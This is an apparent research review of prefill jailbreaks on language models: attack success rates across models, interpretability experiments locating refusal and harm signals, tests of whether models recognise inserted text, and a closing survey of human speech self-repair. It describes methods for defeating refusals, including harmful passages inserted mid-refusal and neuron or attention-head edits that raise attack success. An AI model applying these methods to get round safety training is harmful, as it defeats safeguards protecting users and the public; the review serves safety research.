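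Lyu and colleagues compared this attack with an ordinary prefill on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained further on ordinary refusals. They tested both attacks on 330 harmful requests, with harmful passages of the same length. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time when the passage interrupted a refusal and 75.3% when it opened the answer. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the preceding refusal text had no measurable effect.

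A safe opening therefore makes refusal more likely, but a later harmful passage can undo that effect. A developer who trains a model to start every risky answer with a refusal, or who checks only the first few words, leaves the rest of the answer unprotected. Lyu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to recover from harmful openings, and it still failed on 18.4% to 34.3% of requests when the harmful passage came in the middle of a refusal.

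The keyword matching probably exaggerates these rates. It would count a model as a safety failure if the model switched to harmless advice without a stock refusal phrase, or if it finished a long harmful sentence and refused only after the 50 checked tokens. This affects the comparison between the two attacks much less, because the same rule applied to both.

The experiment also requires someone to insert the harmful passage, but *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes answers that changed direction without inserted text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful data, gave it 110 harmful requests, and grouped the requests by how strongly the model initially favoured refusing. In a group of 68 requests with a fairly strong preference for refusal, 52 still led to harmful text. In a group of ten with a weaker preference, nine answers began with a refusal and then became harmful.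 The result shows that a model can write a refusal and then abandon it without anyone inserting text. However, harmful training had damaged this model, so we can't conclude that intact models often do the same.

### What a fixed opening can show

These tests give good evidence about cause and effect because only the earlier text changes, while the model and the request stay the same. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the rest of the answer must come from that text. Observing that harmful answers tend to have compliant openings is weaker evidence, because some requests could lead to both.

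Prefill tests do not show how often a model gives harmful responses without a prefill, because they leave out the chance that the model writes a harmful opening itself. In the study by Struppek and colleagues, Qwen3-Next Thinking produced 20,585 responses to 179 requests without a prefill, and only one request ever led to a response that both judges scored as seriously harmful. With prefills, 75.4% of the requests did. The first result is a better guide to what an ordinary user would encounter, and the second to what someone who can write the start of the model's response could obtain.

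The fixed text is also not the model's own, and some models can detect this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, so that a change of answer would not simply be a refusal. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed. It never identified unaltered text as foreign.

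Recognising the inserted text was partly separate from resisting it. When the text was the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without flagging the text. In one example, the model finished a passage praising blockbuster games and then, in a new paragraph, said it would lean towards indie games. Kim and colleagues describe the same pattern, but here the text contained nothing harmful.

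If a model resists a prefill because the text looks like someone else's, it might still continue a harmful opening that it wrote itself. A prefill test would then make the model look safer than it is. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models records of seriously harmful actions that they had supposedly taken, and Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no comparable records of the model's own misconduct to use as a control. An unusual prefill could also make a model look less safe than it is, by pushing it into a situation that it would never reach by itself. To settle the matter, researchers would have to collect the rare harmful openings that a model writes without a prefill and measure how often it recovers from them.

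### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. Lyu and colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues' main models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters. They also tried unfinished requests on two older closed models, and for every phrase the average harm score was below 0.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 0.05 for GPT-4o. Struppek and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, from 0.6 billion to at least 671 billion parameters, but their newest models are from late 2025.

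A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's open models under attacks that change only the user's request. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against the first generation, 19.0% against the second, 33.7% against the third and 12.3% against the fourth. Although the models also differ in size and none of the attacks used a prefill, the rates vary so much that a result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 is a poor guide to Gemma 4.

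In the most recent prefill tests, Brůna and colleagues gave the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3 Flash Preview (released in December 2025), DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025). Without a prefill, the only harmful answer came from Gemini. A fixed compliant opening raised the rate of harmful answers to 78% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek, and an opening written for each request raised it to 83% and 56%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1% with either opening. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the responses, but when one of the researchers rescored 100 of DeepSeek's own responses by hand, the scores matched exactly in 92 cases.

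Claude writes one token at a time like the other models, so autoregressive generation evidently doesn't have to make a model susceptible to prefills. The reason for Claude's different result is less clear. Training may be responsible, since Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefills among the things it evaluates. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise text it did not write. They tested it through Anthropic's own interface, where a separate safety filter could also have contributed. Outside researchers can't repeat the test that way on Claude models from version 4.6 onwards, because those models no longer accept prefills.

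## What measurements inside the model show

When a model continues a harmful prefill, its output doesn't show whether it detected the harm. To find out, researchers read the numbers the model computes as it processes text, then change some of them and see whether the output changes.

### Reading and editing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token draw on those at earlier tokens, but not later ones.

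A probe is a classifier that only reads activations. Two other methods change what the model computes. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another, or add a fixed pattern of numbers to them. If the output changes, those activations affect it. Attention knockout stops some tokens from drawing on certain earlier tokens, which shows how much the output depends on that connection.

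Edits of this kind need controls, because almost any large disturbance can stop a harmful answer. In one of Kwon's experiments, replacing the activations at the start of a prefilled answer with average activations from harmful requests restored refusals in 100% of cases. Average activations from harmless requests also did so in 100% of cases, so the edit had only disrupted the continuation, and the result isn't evidence that information about harm caused the refusals.

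### Recognising harm without refusing

Kwon's main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. The model refused every request when there was no prefill, but only 3% when its response was prefilled with a three-word affirmative opening. The probe's average harm score, out of 1, was 0.975 for harmful requests the model complied with, 0.966 for those it refused, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

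The prefill could not have changed these scores. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the prefill begins, and those activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The comparison between 0.975 and 0.966 is also weaker than it looks. The model refused hardly any requests under the prefill, so Kwon took the refused group from the run without one, and the two groups consist of almost the same requests.

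The finding that the model forms a strong harm signal before it answers and then complies anyway still holds. Kwon found the same combination in three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill also cut refusals in two larger models, from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

A weaker prefill provides a better test because it produces both outcomes, with the model refusing 41 requests and complying with 29. The harm score predicted which requests the model refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. With only 70 requests this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the harm signal still influences the answer and that a strong prefill outweighs it.

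These results have two limitations. The probe was trained on AdvBench and is tuned to its phrasing. It gave harmful requests from another test set, XSTest, an average score of only 0.49. Harmless XSTest requests with alarming words scored 0.21, so the probe detects more than vocabulary. Kwon also identified refusals by matching a list of stock phrases. In a sample of 50 longer prefilled answers, 48 contained no such phrase, and 45 of those 48 were harmful when read in full. The large drop in refusals is therefore real, but phrase matching is less reliable for the partial effects described below, where some answers without a stock phrase were harmless evasions.

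A reading at the prompt also can't show what happens as the model processes the prefill. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked a refusal signal and a harm signal through the prefill token by token. The refusal signal was how strongly the activations pointed towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal was the same measure for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened during the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still above that level and remained detectable once the model began writing. When an attack failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during the answer.

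Some of this decline may reflect the wording of the prefill. Kwon found that the harm signal at the start of the answer was 2.80 without a prefill, 0.22 with the affirmative opening, and −0.82 with an opening that promised a fun fact. Because the fun-fact opening lowered the signal even more, the drop with the affirmative opening may not be suppression. Activations within an answer depend heavily on the words at that position, so a weak refusal signal after compliant words doesn't prove that the model has dropped an earlier decision to refuse.

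Roleplay attacks also test whether recognizing harm is separate from refusing it, because the text around the request could change how the model reads it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, with and without a fictional framing. When the framing overcame a refusal, the activations at the request still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless, so the framing had mostly not hidden the harm from the model. The difference was smaller at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and reversing selected changes there restored refusals.

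*HARC* (2026) reports that an attack called CodeAttack suppresses both the harm signal and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, and that the harm signal appears only after the model starts answering. Recognizing harm without refusing is therefore typical of prefills and some roleplay, but not of every successful attack.

### The early response window

If the model has the information that a request is harmful but doesn't act on it, adding that information during the answer might bring the refusal back. Kwon added the pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests to the model's activations at different points in prefilled answers. Adding it over the first half of the response led to refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it only at the onset led to refusals in 9% of cases, and adding it only over the second half led to refusals in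 6%, even at double strength.

The whole window consisted of the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so the first half was only a few words, made up of the prefill and about seven of the model's own tokens. Editing only the first third worked just as well. The edit had to include the prefill, because adding the pattern only to the model's own tokens produced refusals in at most 3% of cases. The experiment doesn't cover later points, such as the start of the next sentence, where models often refuse.

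The harm pattern explained only part of the effect. In a closely related test with the same model, it restored 48% of refusals, while random patterns of the same size restored 14% on average and 60% at most. Reversal also depended on the opening, succeeding 86% of the time after a one-word prefill but only 6% to 12% of the time after a longer one that promised detailed instructions.

Adding the model's own refusal activations worked better. Kwon averaged the activations from the early part of ordinary refusals, subtracted the average activations of prefilled answers, and added the difference to the activations of new prefilled answers. The difference was calculated from 260 requests and tested on 100 others. The model refused 74% of the time when the edit covered the first half of the response. Adding a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Phi-3-mini, a model from another family,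 refused 69% of the time with the same method.

The transplanted pattern raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The pattern comes from text in which the model was apologising, so if it just pushed the model to apologise, it should also have made the model refuse harmless requests. The model's answers evidently still depended on information about the request, so its recognition of harm can influence the answer once something counteracts the opening.

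### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

These edits show where a refusal can return, but not how the prefill prevents it. The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise activate, or the model might just continue the prefill as it would any other text.

Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the first few tokens of the model's own text to the prefill. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%, and blocking attention to the prefill later in the answer gave 4%.

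In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, the same knockout reduced the share of continuations with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the knockout reduced the share from 68% to 30%, while the control reduced it only to 66%.

The base model's harmful text depended on early access to the prefill in the same way as the chat model's, even though a base model has no trained refusal for a prefill to disable. Autoregressive consistency explains both cases, since each model uses the prefill to predict what comes next. Safety training mainly changes what happens when the prefill's influence weakens. When the knockout made compliant words less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

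This doesn't rule out some active suppression in the chat model. Kwon's experiment shows that ordinary continuation is enough to account for much of the effect. Because it is also the simpler explanation, it is the better one until someone finds evidence of a separate mechanism. The knockout also left about three quarters of the chat model's answers without a refusal. One reason is that a model computes its first new token from the activations at the last token of the prefill, which the knockout didn't change, and that new token then influences the tokens after it.

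When Kwon used the knockout to block the model's access to the prefill throughout the answer, harmful content fell from 51% to 3%, but refusals rose only to 29%. So the model often stopped producing harmful text without declining the request.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to today's leading models. The patching and transplant experiments used two models with 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the knockout still reduced harmful content, but the rise in refusals did not clearly recur.

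### The search for a control point

Kwon looked for one small part of the model that refusal depends on and didn't find it. Developers could have protected or strengthened such a part. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel, and switching off any single head left refusals of ordinary harmful requests at 100%. Switching off all attention removed the refusals, but only because the model then wrote gibberish. With the weaker prefill, the best single pattern in the activations predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.73, while a probe that used all the activations reached about 0.85. The decision seems to involve many parts of the model, although in one of the other models a single pattern did as well as the full probe.

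In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under an attack that moves a short phrase inviting continuation to a position after the user's message. A few attention heads in the middle and later layers had unusually large effects on whether the attack succeeded. The researchers called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if switching it off made it succeed less often. In the Llama model, amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%. Amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

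These results are compatible with Kwon's. If many heads contribute to refusal, removing one from a model that refuses everything may change nothing, because the others compensate. Deng and colleagues worked with models that the attack had already pushed partway towards compliance, where a smaller influence can change the outcome. The safety heads seem to help Llama recognise harm, whereas in Qwen they mainly affect refusal. When the models were asked to judge whether requests were harmful, switching off these heads cut the share of harmful requests that Llama recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%, but left Qwen's at 97.1%.

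Kim and colleagues tested individual neurons, the units that process each token's activations between attention steps, which Kwon did not do. They used chat versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters each. They defined termination neurons as those whose activity correlates with full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. To find continuation neurons, they looked for neurons that became active at sentence endings when the model was instructed to keep writing, but not when it was instructed to stop at harmful content.

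They then multiplied the activity of these neurons while the models answered unfinished harmful requests. Doubling the activity of the termination neurons made the models refuse earlier and produce less harmful text. Quadrupling it made them refuse less often and produce a lot of unrelated text. Strengthening the continuation neurons increased the share of harmful answers, and on XSTest it also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

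The continuation neurons make up less than 1% of the neurons of their type, a more compact target than anything Kwon found. When their activity was reduced to a quarter of normal, the models refused more harmful requests on XSTest and helped with almost as many harmless ones. Qwen3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 42.8% to 42.0%. Gemma scored about 25% with or without the edit. Guessing would give the same score on a test with four options, so we can't tell from it whether the edit did any damage.

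The termination neurons respond to sentence endings in any kind of text, so they don't control refusal specifically. Strengthening them probably helps because models tend to delay a refusal until the sentence is over, and can refuse sooner if it ends sooner. That would also explain why only a narrow range of strengthening helps, since a model pushed too hard to end its sentences soon stops making sense. A comparison with equally strong edits to randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the benefit depends on these particular ones.

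### Whether models recognise words put in their mouths

A model could also resist a prefill by recognizing that it didn't write the text. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 1,085 harmful requests, with and without a prefill, and was asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the prefilled answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average.

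The models didn't necessarily recognise the other three quarters as prefilled, because a model may also fail to claim answers it wrote itself. Across all the requests, Qwen3-4B claimed 11.2% of its prefilled answers and only 15.9% of those it had written without a prefill. The researchers therefore focus on the difference between the two rates. Where the prefill had changed the model's behaviour, the difference was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74.1 percentage points, and even that model claimed 12.7% of the prefilled answers. Models with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters showed little difference or claimed the prefilled answers more often. Qwen3-32B, though larger than Qwen3-14B, claimed about 86% of its answers in both conditions over the full set of requests.

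A large difference may not reflect recognition of authorship. In these cases, the model gave a harmful answer with the prefill and usually refused without it. A model that disowns anything harmful would therefore do well on this test even without detecting that someone else had written the opening.

Several results suggest that the difference depends largely on judgements about harm. The models' explanations for their denials mostly cited policy, a safety failure or a lack of intent. When Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim removed a pattern associated with refusal from six of the models, the difference shrank to within six percentage points of zero in all six. Removing random patterns also reduced it in some models, so the difference doesn't depend on this pattern alone. With harmless prefills, the difference nearly vanished for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B but persisted for two Gemma models, which must have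 been responding to something other than harm.

The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a prefill. Further training on the question about intent improved the answers of all six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, but it didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most models more likely to comply with harmful prefills, by up to 28.6 percentage points, so a model can evidently get better at answering the question about intent without getting better at resisting a prefill.

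Wang and colleagues used harmless preference questions, which avoids confusing harm with authorship. When questioned more explicitly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text as foreign, while a conflict with their own preference mainly affected whether they returned to their original answer. Some detection was superficial. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models identified the text as foreign.

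Larger models also respond differently to their own text even when no one asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions. Each model was most certain about the next token when it read its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and strongest at about 70 billion, so the small models in Kwon's main experiments may lack a signal that larger ones have.

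They also studied how Llama 3.1 70B reports a prefill. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with haggis. Across five such topics, the model's probability of reporting the prefill ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's message with those from a request specifically about haggis, or the equivalent for the other topics. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to compare the answer with the topic it had planned.

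The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the model assessed that answer. The model therefore made the comparison when it had to give a verdict, without relying on any check it had made while writing.

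## How speakers stop and correct themselves

People check their speech as they talk, and they often break off mid-sentence to change what they just said. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) cites an estimate that speakers revise about one utterance in ten. They still leave many mistakes uncorrected. In a 1908 collection of slips of the tongue, speakers had corrected 70–80% of their sound errors and 50–63% of their wrong words.

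### Planning while talking

Speech production is incremental, meaning speakers begin a sentence before planning all of it. *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) divides this process into stages that can overlap. The speaker forms a message, finds words and a grammatical structure for it, and turns the result into instructions for the mouth. While saying one phrase, the speaker is already preparing the next.

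Levelt asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw each pattern from the recording. Some of their mistakes came from the phrase they were preparing. One speaker said, in translation, "Entrance to yellow, uh, to grey. Go on to yellow", using a colour that belonged in the next instruction. In 28 of 187 colour mistakes, the wrong colour was the one due next, compared with about 19 expected by chance. More mistakes came from confusing similar colours, such as saying orange for pink.

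Speakers plan as they go, so they may also realize partway through that they have started the wrong sentence. Another of Levelt's speakers began "We go straight on or ...", stopped, and started again from the entrance to the pattern.

### The parts of a repair

The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, about one for every three. A typical example is "Go from left again to, uh ..., from pink again to blue". The reparandum, the speech being corrected, is "left". The speaker says three more syllables, "again to", before breaking off with the editing term "uh". The speaker then returns to "from", one word before the mistake, and replaces "left" with "pink".

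Levelt sorted the repairs by what had prompted them.

| Kind of repair | Number | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the speaker said something wrong | 399 (42%) | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
| Appropriateness: the words were correct but unclear or imprecise | 290 (30%) | "with a blue spot, a blue disc at the upper end" |
| Covert: the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing | 236 (25%) | "Then right, uh, grey" |
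| Change of message: the speaker decided to say something else first | 10 (1%) | "We go straight on or ... We come in via red" |
| Too confused to classify | 24 (2.5%) | |

Levelt took covert repairs as a sign that speakers can catch trouble before they say it. But nobody can tell from the recording what the trouble was, or whether there was any. Speakers hesitated more often before colour names that are rare in Dutch, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between hesitation and word frequency. Word frequency was not reliably linked to colour mistakes. Many of the hesitations therefore probably came from a slow search for the right word rather than from a wrong word caught in time.

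Editing terms give the listener a hint about what is coming. Speakers used "no" and "sorry" mostly after errors, and never used the Dutch word for "thus" after one. The most common term was "uh", which speakers tended to use when the trouble had just occurred. When they corrected a wrong word, they said "uh" in 33% of cases if they had stopped partway through that word, but in only 15% if they had gone on to later words.

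The grammar of the abandoned words also limits how the speaker can continue. Levelt found that a repair sounds right if completing the broken phrase and joining it to the repair with "and" would make a grammatical sentence. "To the right is a green, a blue node" works because "to the right is a green node and a blue node" is grammatical. "With his sister he talked frequently, uh, his mother he talked frequently" fails unless the speaker repeats "with" before "his mother".

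### The main interruption rule

Levelt proposed that speakers stop talking as soon as they notice something to repair, which he called the main interruption rule. He allowed for a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds (ms) or less. Under this rule speakers ignore grammar when they stop, and many of his examples fit. One speaker broke off inside a wrong colour name ("to the ye.., to the orange node"). Another went past the mistake and stopped inside a later, correct word ("Straight on to no- ... oh no sorry, right to node red").

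However, speakers stopped at the end of a phrase more often than chance would predict. When they went on for at least a syllable after the reparandum, 66% of their stops between words came at the end of a phrase. Levelt counted off the same number of words in other sentences by the same speakers, and 58% of those points came at the end of a phrase. Speakers may notice the mistake but finish the phrase before stopping, which would break the rule that they stop at once. Or they may stop at once but be more likely to notice mistakes near the end of a phrase.

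To decide between these explanations, Levelt examined 400 repairs in which the speaker had stopped right after the reparandum and so had not prolonged their speech to complete a phrase. If speakers talk on in order to complete phrases, these immediate stops should have come at phrase ends less often than delayed stops. Instead, 74% of the immediate stops came at phrase ends. Levelt concluded that phrase structure affects when speakers detect trouble but not how they stop.

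The 74% may reflect little more than where the mistakes were, because the troublesome word often came last in its phrase. A speaker who stops right after such a word stops at a phrase end whether or not they meant to. In Levelt's own count of colour mistakes, 329 of 472 (70%) were on the last word of a phrase.

Levelt's better evidence comes from checking every colour name in the descriptions against the patterns. Speakers had corrected 218 of those 472 mistakes, or 46%. They corrected about 15% of mistakes well inside a phrase and 57% of those on its last word. A habit of finishing phrases couldn't produce this difference, because corrections made after the end of the phrase were counted too. *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2019) reports Levelt's later explanation that early in a phrase speakers need their attention for planning the message,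 and later they have more to spare for checking.

The colour data have two limitations, though. Levelt treated every uncorrected mistake as undetected, but a speaker can notice a wrong colour and let it pass, perhaps more readily with half a phrase still to say. The last word of a phrase may also matter more to the listener, who may be able to manage without the colour in "the blue dot" but not in "to blue", where it is the whole point of the instruction.

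Levelt had to make one exception to the rule, because speakers tend to finish words that are not wrong. They broke off inside the reparandum in 23% of error repairs but in only 7% of appropriateness repairs. He explained that listeners take a broken-off word as one to discard, which would mislead them if the word only needed refining. In the other 77% of error repairs, speakers completed the wrong word or went beyond it, and Levelt assumed that they had not noticed the mistake sooner.

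In *Word interruption in self-repairing*, Brédart (1991) tested that assumption on 1,225 repairs. If detection takes time, a speaker who notices a mistake is more likely to still be saying the word if it is long. Speakers broke off long wrong words more often than short ones, and length mattered less for words that were unsuitable but not wrong. Levelt's account predicts both results.

### Stopping when the correction is ready

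The rule is hard to test because a recording shows when the wrong word starts, when speech stops and when the correction starts, but not when the speaker detects the error. Researchers instead measure the time from the error to the cutoff and from the cutoff to the repair.

Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, published the first repair timings for spontaneous speech. They measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many corrections followed the cutoff with almost no pause, faster than any theory of the time predicted. In Levelt's account, speakers plan the correction only after they stop, which should leave a gap. Blackmer and Mitton concluded that the callers had planned their corrections while still talking.

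That doesn't yet prove that people choose to keep talking after they notice a mistake. Stopping also takes time, and a speaker could plan the correction between deciding to stop and falling silent. Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008) addressed this in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* by comparing major repairs, such as starting a sentence afresh, with minor ones, such as correcting a single sound. A new sentence takes longer to plan than a sound, so speakers who stopped as soon as they noticed a mistake would need a longer silence before a major repair. Speakers who kept talking until they were ready to correct it could begin either kind promptly.

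Seyfeddinipur and colleagues concluded from the intervals in 448 repairs that speakers stop when they are ready to produce the repair. In their account, speakers prefer fluency to accuracy, so they keep talking to avoid a silence, even though stopping at once would spare the listener further faulty words.

Later experiments support a middle position. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite work in which speakers sometimes postponed stopping until they had planned the repair. Nooteboom and Quené describe another experiment in which speakers could stop very quickly after detecting an error but did not always do so. Brédart's finding about long words fits either view, since a long word gives the speaker more time both to notice the mistake and to prepare the correction. The main interruption rule therefore describes how fast people can stop better than it describes what they usually do. Fluent adults, like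 language models, routinely add a few more words to a sentence they already know is faulty.

Corpora such as these are the best evidence of how people speak without an experimenter's direction, including how often they correct themselves, where they break off and how long they pause, but they are poor evidence of why people do these things. Researchers can't control which words the speakers choose or which mistakes they make, and words at the end of a phrase differ in many ways from words inside it. In an experiment, researchers can provoke a particular mistake or signal people to stop at a known moment. But people reciting tongue twisters or naming pictures don't have to plan a message of their own, and they have no listener waiting for them to continue.

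### Inner and outer checks

Levelt proposed that speakers notice their mistakes through a perceptual loop. They listen to themselves with the same comprehension system that they use for other people, and compare what their words mean with what they intended. In the outer loop they listen to speech they have already produced, and in the inner loop they examine the plan for a word before saying it. Levelt favoured this theory partly because people can already spot errors in other people's speech, so it needs no second error detector.

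The inner loop is needed because some corrections come too soon for the outer loop to have caused them. In *Error Monitoring in Speech Production*, Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001) turned the theory into a computer model. They estimated that hearing a word takes 50 ms, recognising it 100 ms, comparing it with the intended word 50 ms, and stopping 150 ms. The total of 350 ms is nearly the length of an average word at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Yet people sometimes stop after a single sound, as in "v- horizontal", where the speaker had begun to say "vertical".

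When Hartsuiker and Kolk removed the inner loop from the model, it took much longer to stop after an error than real speakers do. With the inner loop, its timings fitted the data. They also had the model plan the stop and the correction in parallel, which let it reproduce the short pauses that earlier theories had trouble explaining.

People can also detect errors that they can't hear. They report slips when they recite tongue twisters silently, and they catch many errors when loud noise masks their voice. In one experiment that Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe, masking reduced the share of errors that speakers noticed from 92% to 84% when the tongue or lips made a sound in the wrong place. For errors of voicing, such as "b" for "p", the share fell from 72% to 19%. Speakers can evidently feel some errors in the mouth but rely on hearing to notice others.

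The inner check can stop a mistake before it is spoken. In experiments designed to make people swap the first sounds of two words, participants made fewer swaps when the result would have been obscene. Their skin showed a stronger stress response on those trials even when they said the words correctly, which suggests that they had formed the obscene phrase and held it back.

Nooteboom and Quené doubt that speakers often stop a sound error before any of it is spoken. In two experiments with four-word tongue twisters, they found that speakers who detect an error internally usually take longer to stop than to start speaking. The first sound is already out by the time they stop, as in "b.. good beer". On this view, the inner check rarely prevents a sound error but does keep it short. However, their tasks demanded fast speech with nothing at stake, and the obscenity experiments suggest that people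 can hold back more when a slip would be embarrassing.

Nooteboom and Quené also found that speakers caught fewer errors in the middle of a word than at its start. Levelt found the reverse pattern for phrases, so checking evidently doesn't improve towards the end of every unit of speech. They suggest that speakers pay less attention to sounds that are easy to predict, as the later sounds of a word usually are.

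In *Testing a theory of repairing segmental speech errors* (2019), the same researchers analysed slips by 230 Dutch speakers. The times from error to cutoff formed two overlapping groups, divided at 432 ms. The researchers interpret the early group as errors caught by the inner check and the late group as errors caught after speech had begun. The two checks seem to be about 500 ms apart, whereas Hartsuiker and Kolk's model implied about 200 ms. Speakers who miss a mistake on the first check may therefore say another word or more before the second check.

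### What a speaker compares

If speakers compare the meaning of their words with the meaning they intended, they should find it hardest to notice a wrong word with a similar meaning. Slevc and Ferreira (2006), in *Halting in single word production*, tested this by supplying the "wrong" word themselves. Students named pictures as fast as they could. On some trials they also heard a word shortly after the picture appeared. They were to carry on if it was the picture's name, and to stop and say nothing if it was any other word.

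For a picture of a lamp, the stop word could be similar in meaning ("candle"), in sound ("landing"), in both ("lantern") or in neither ("package"). The students stopped in time on 38.7% of trials when the word sounded different from the picture's name, but on only 20.8% when it sounded similar. Similarity in meaning made no difference, as they stopped in time on 29.3% of trials with related words and 30.2% with unrelated ones. The average time needed to stop, estimated with a standard calculation, was 284 ms for words that sounded different and 356 ms for words that sounded similar.

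Part of this effect came from the way spoken words unfold. "Landing" starts like "lamp", so a listener can't tell them apart until the third sound, whereas "candle" differs at the first sound. Slevc and Ferreira therefore repeated the experiment with printed words, which the students could see all at once. The gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 5 (37.2% against 32.2%) but was still statistically reliable, and meaning again had no effect.

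The low success rates don't measure how well people can stop in conversation, because during practice the program had adjusted the timing to make the task hard for each student. The contrast between sound and meaning is more useful, because it suggests that the fast check compares the form of words. Such a check would still catch most wrong words, since words like "orange" and "pink" sound different. But it can't account for appropriateness repairs, which made up 30% of Levelt's collection. A speaker who says "a blue spot" and then corrects it to "a blue disc" may have first said exactly the words they had planned. To notice the problem, the speaker has to consider what the listener will understand.

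This task also differs from ordinary self-correction because the students were comparing their plan with a word from a loudspeaker or a screen. If people detect their own errors by some means other than listening, the experiment may show how they respond to outside words but little about how they monitor themselves.

### Competing words as the error signal

Patients with brain damage provide the main evidence that speakers also check their speech by means other than comprehension. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman who had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech but still corrected many of her own sound errors. Her case is hard to reconcile with the perceptual loop, in which speakers check their speech by comprehending it. Other patients understood speech and could spot other people's mistakes but missed their own. Their pattern is easier to reconcile with the loop, because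 monitoring also involves steps such as comparison, which damage could affect separately.

Results with masking noise are also hard to reconcile with the theory. In Nooteboom and Quené's experiments, noise had almost no effect on how often speakers caught errors, even the late ones that the outer loop should detect by ear. But hearing does affect what people think they have said. In another experiment, researchers altered the sound in participants' headphones so that someone who said "green" heard "grey". The participants sometimes accepted the altered word as their own, although by one count they detected about 73% of the changes.

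A rival theory places the error signal inside speech production itself. When a speaker looks for a word, related words become active too, so that "dog" is partly active when the speaker wants "cat". Usually one word wins easily. When two are nearly level, the speaker is more likely to pick the wrong one, and the closeness of the race can serve as a warning. Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, measure this conflict as

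conflict = ln (1 / |a₁ − a₂|)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activation levels of the two competing words. A difference of 0.1 gives a conflict of 2.3, and a difference of 0.01 gives 4.6. The monitor needs no knowledge of which word is correct, and it doesn't have to listen to anything.

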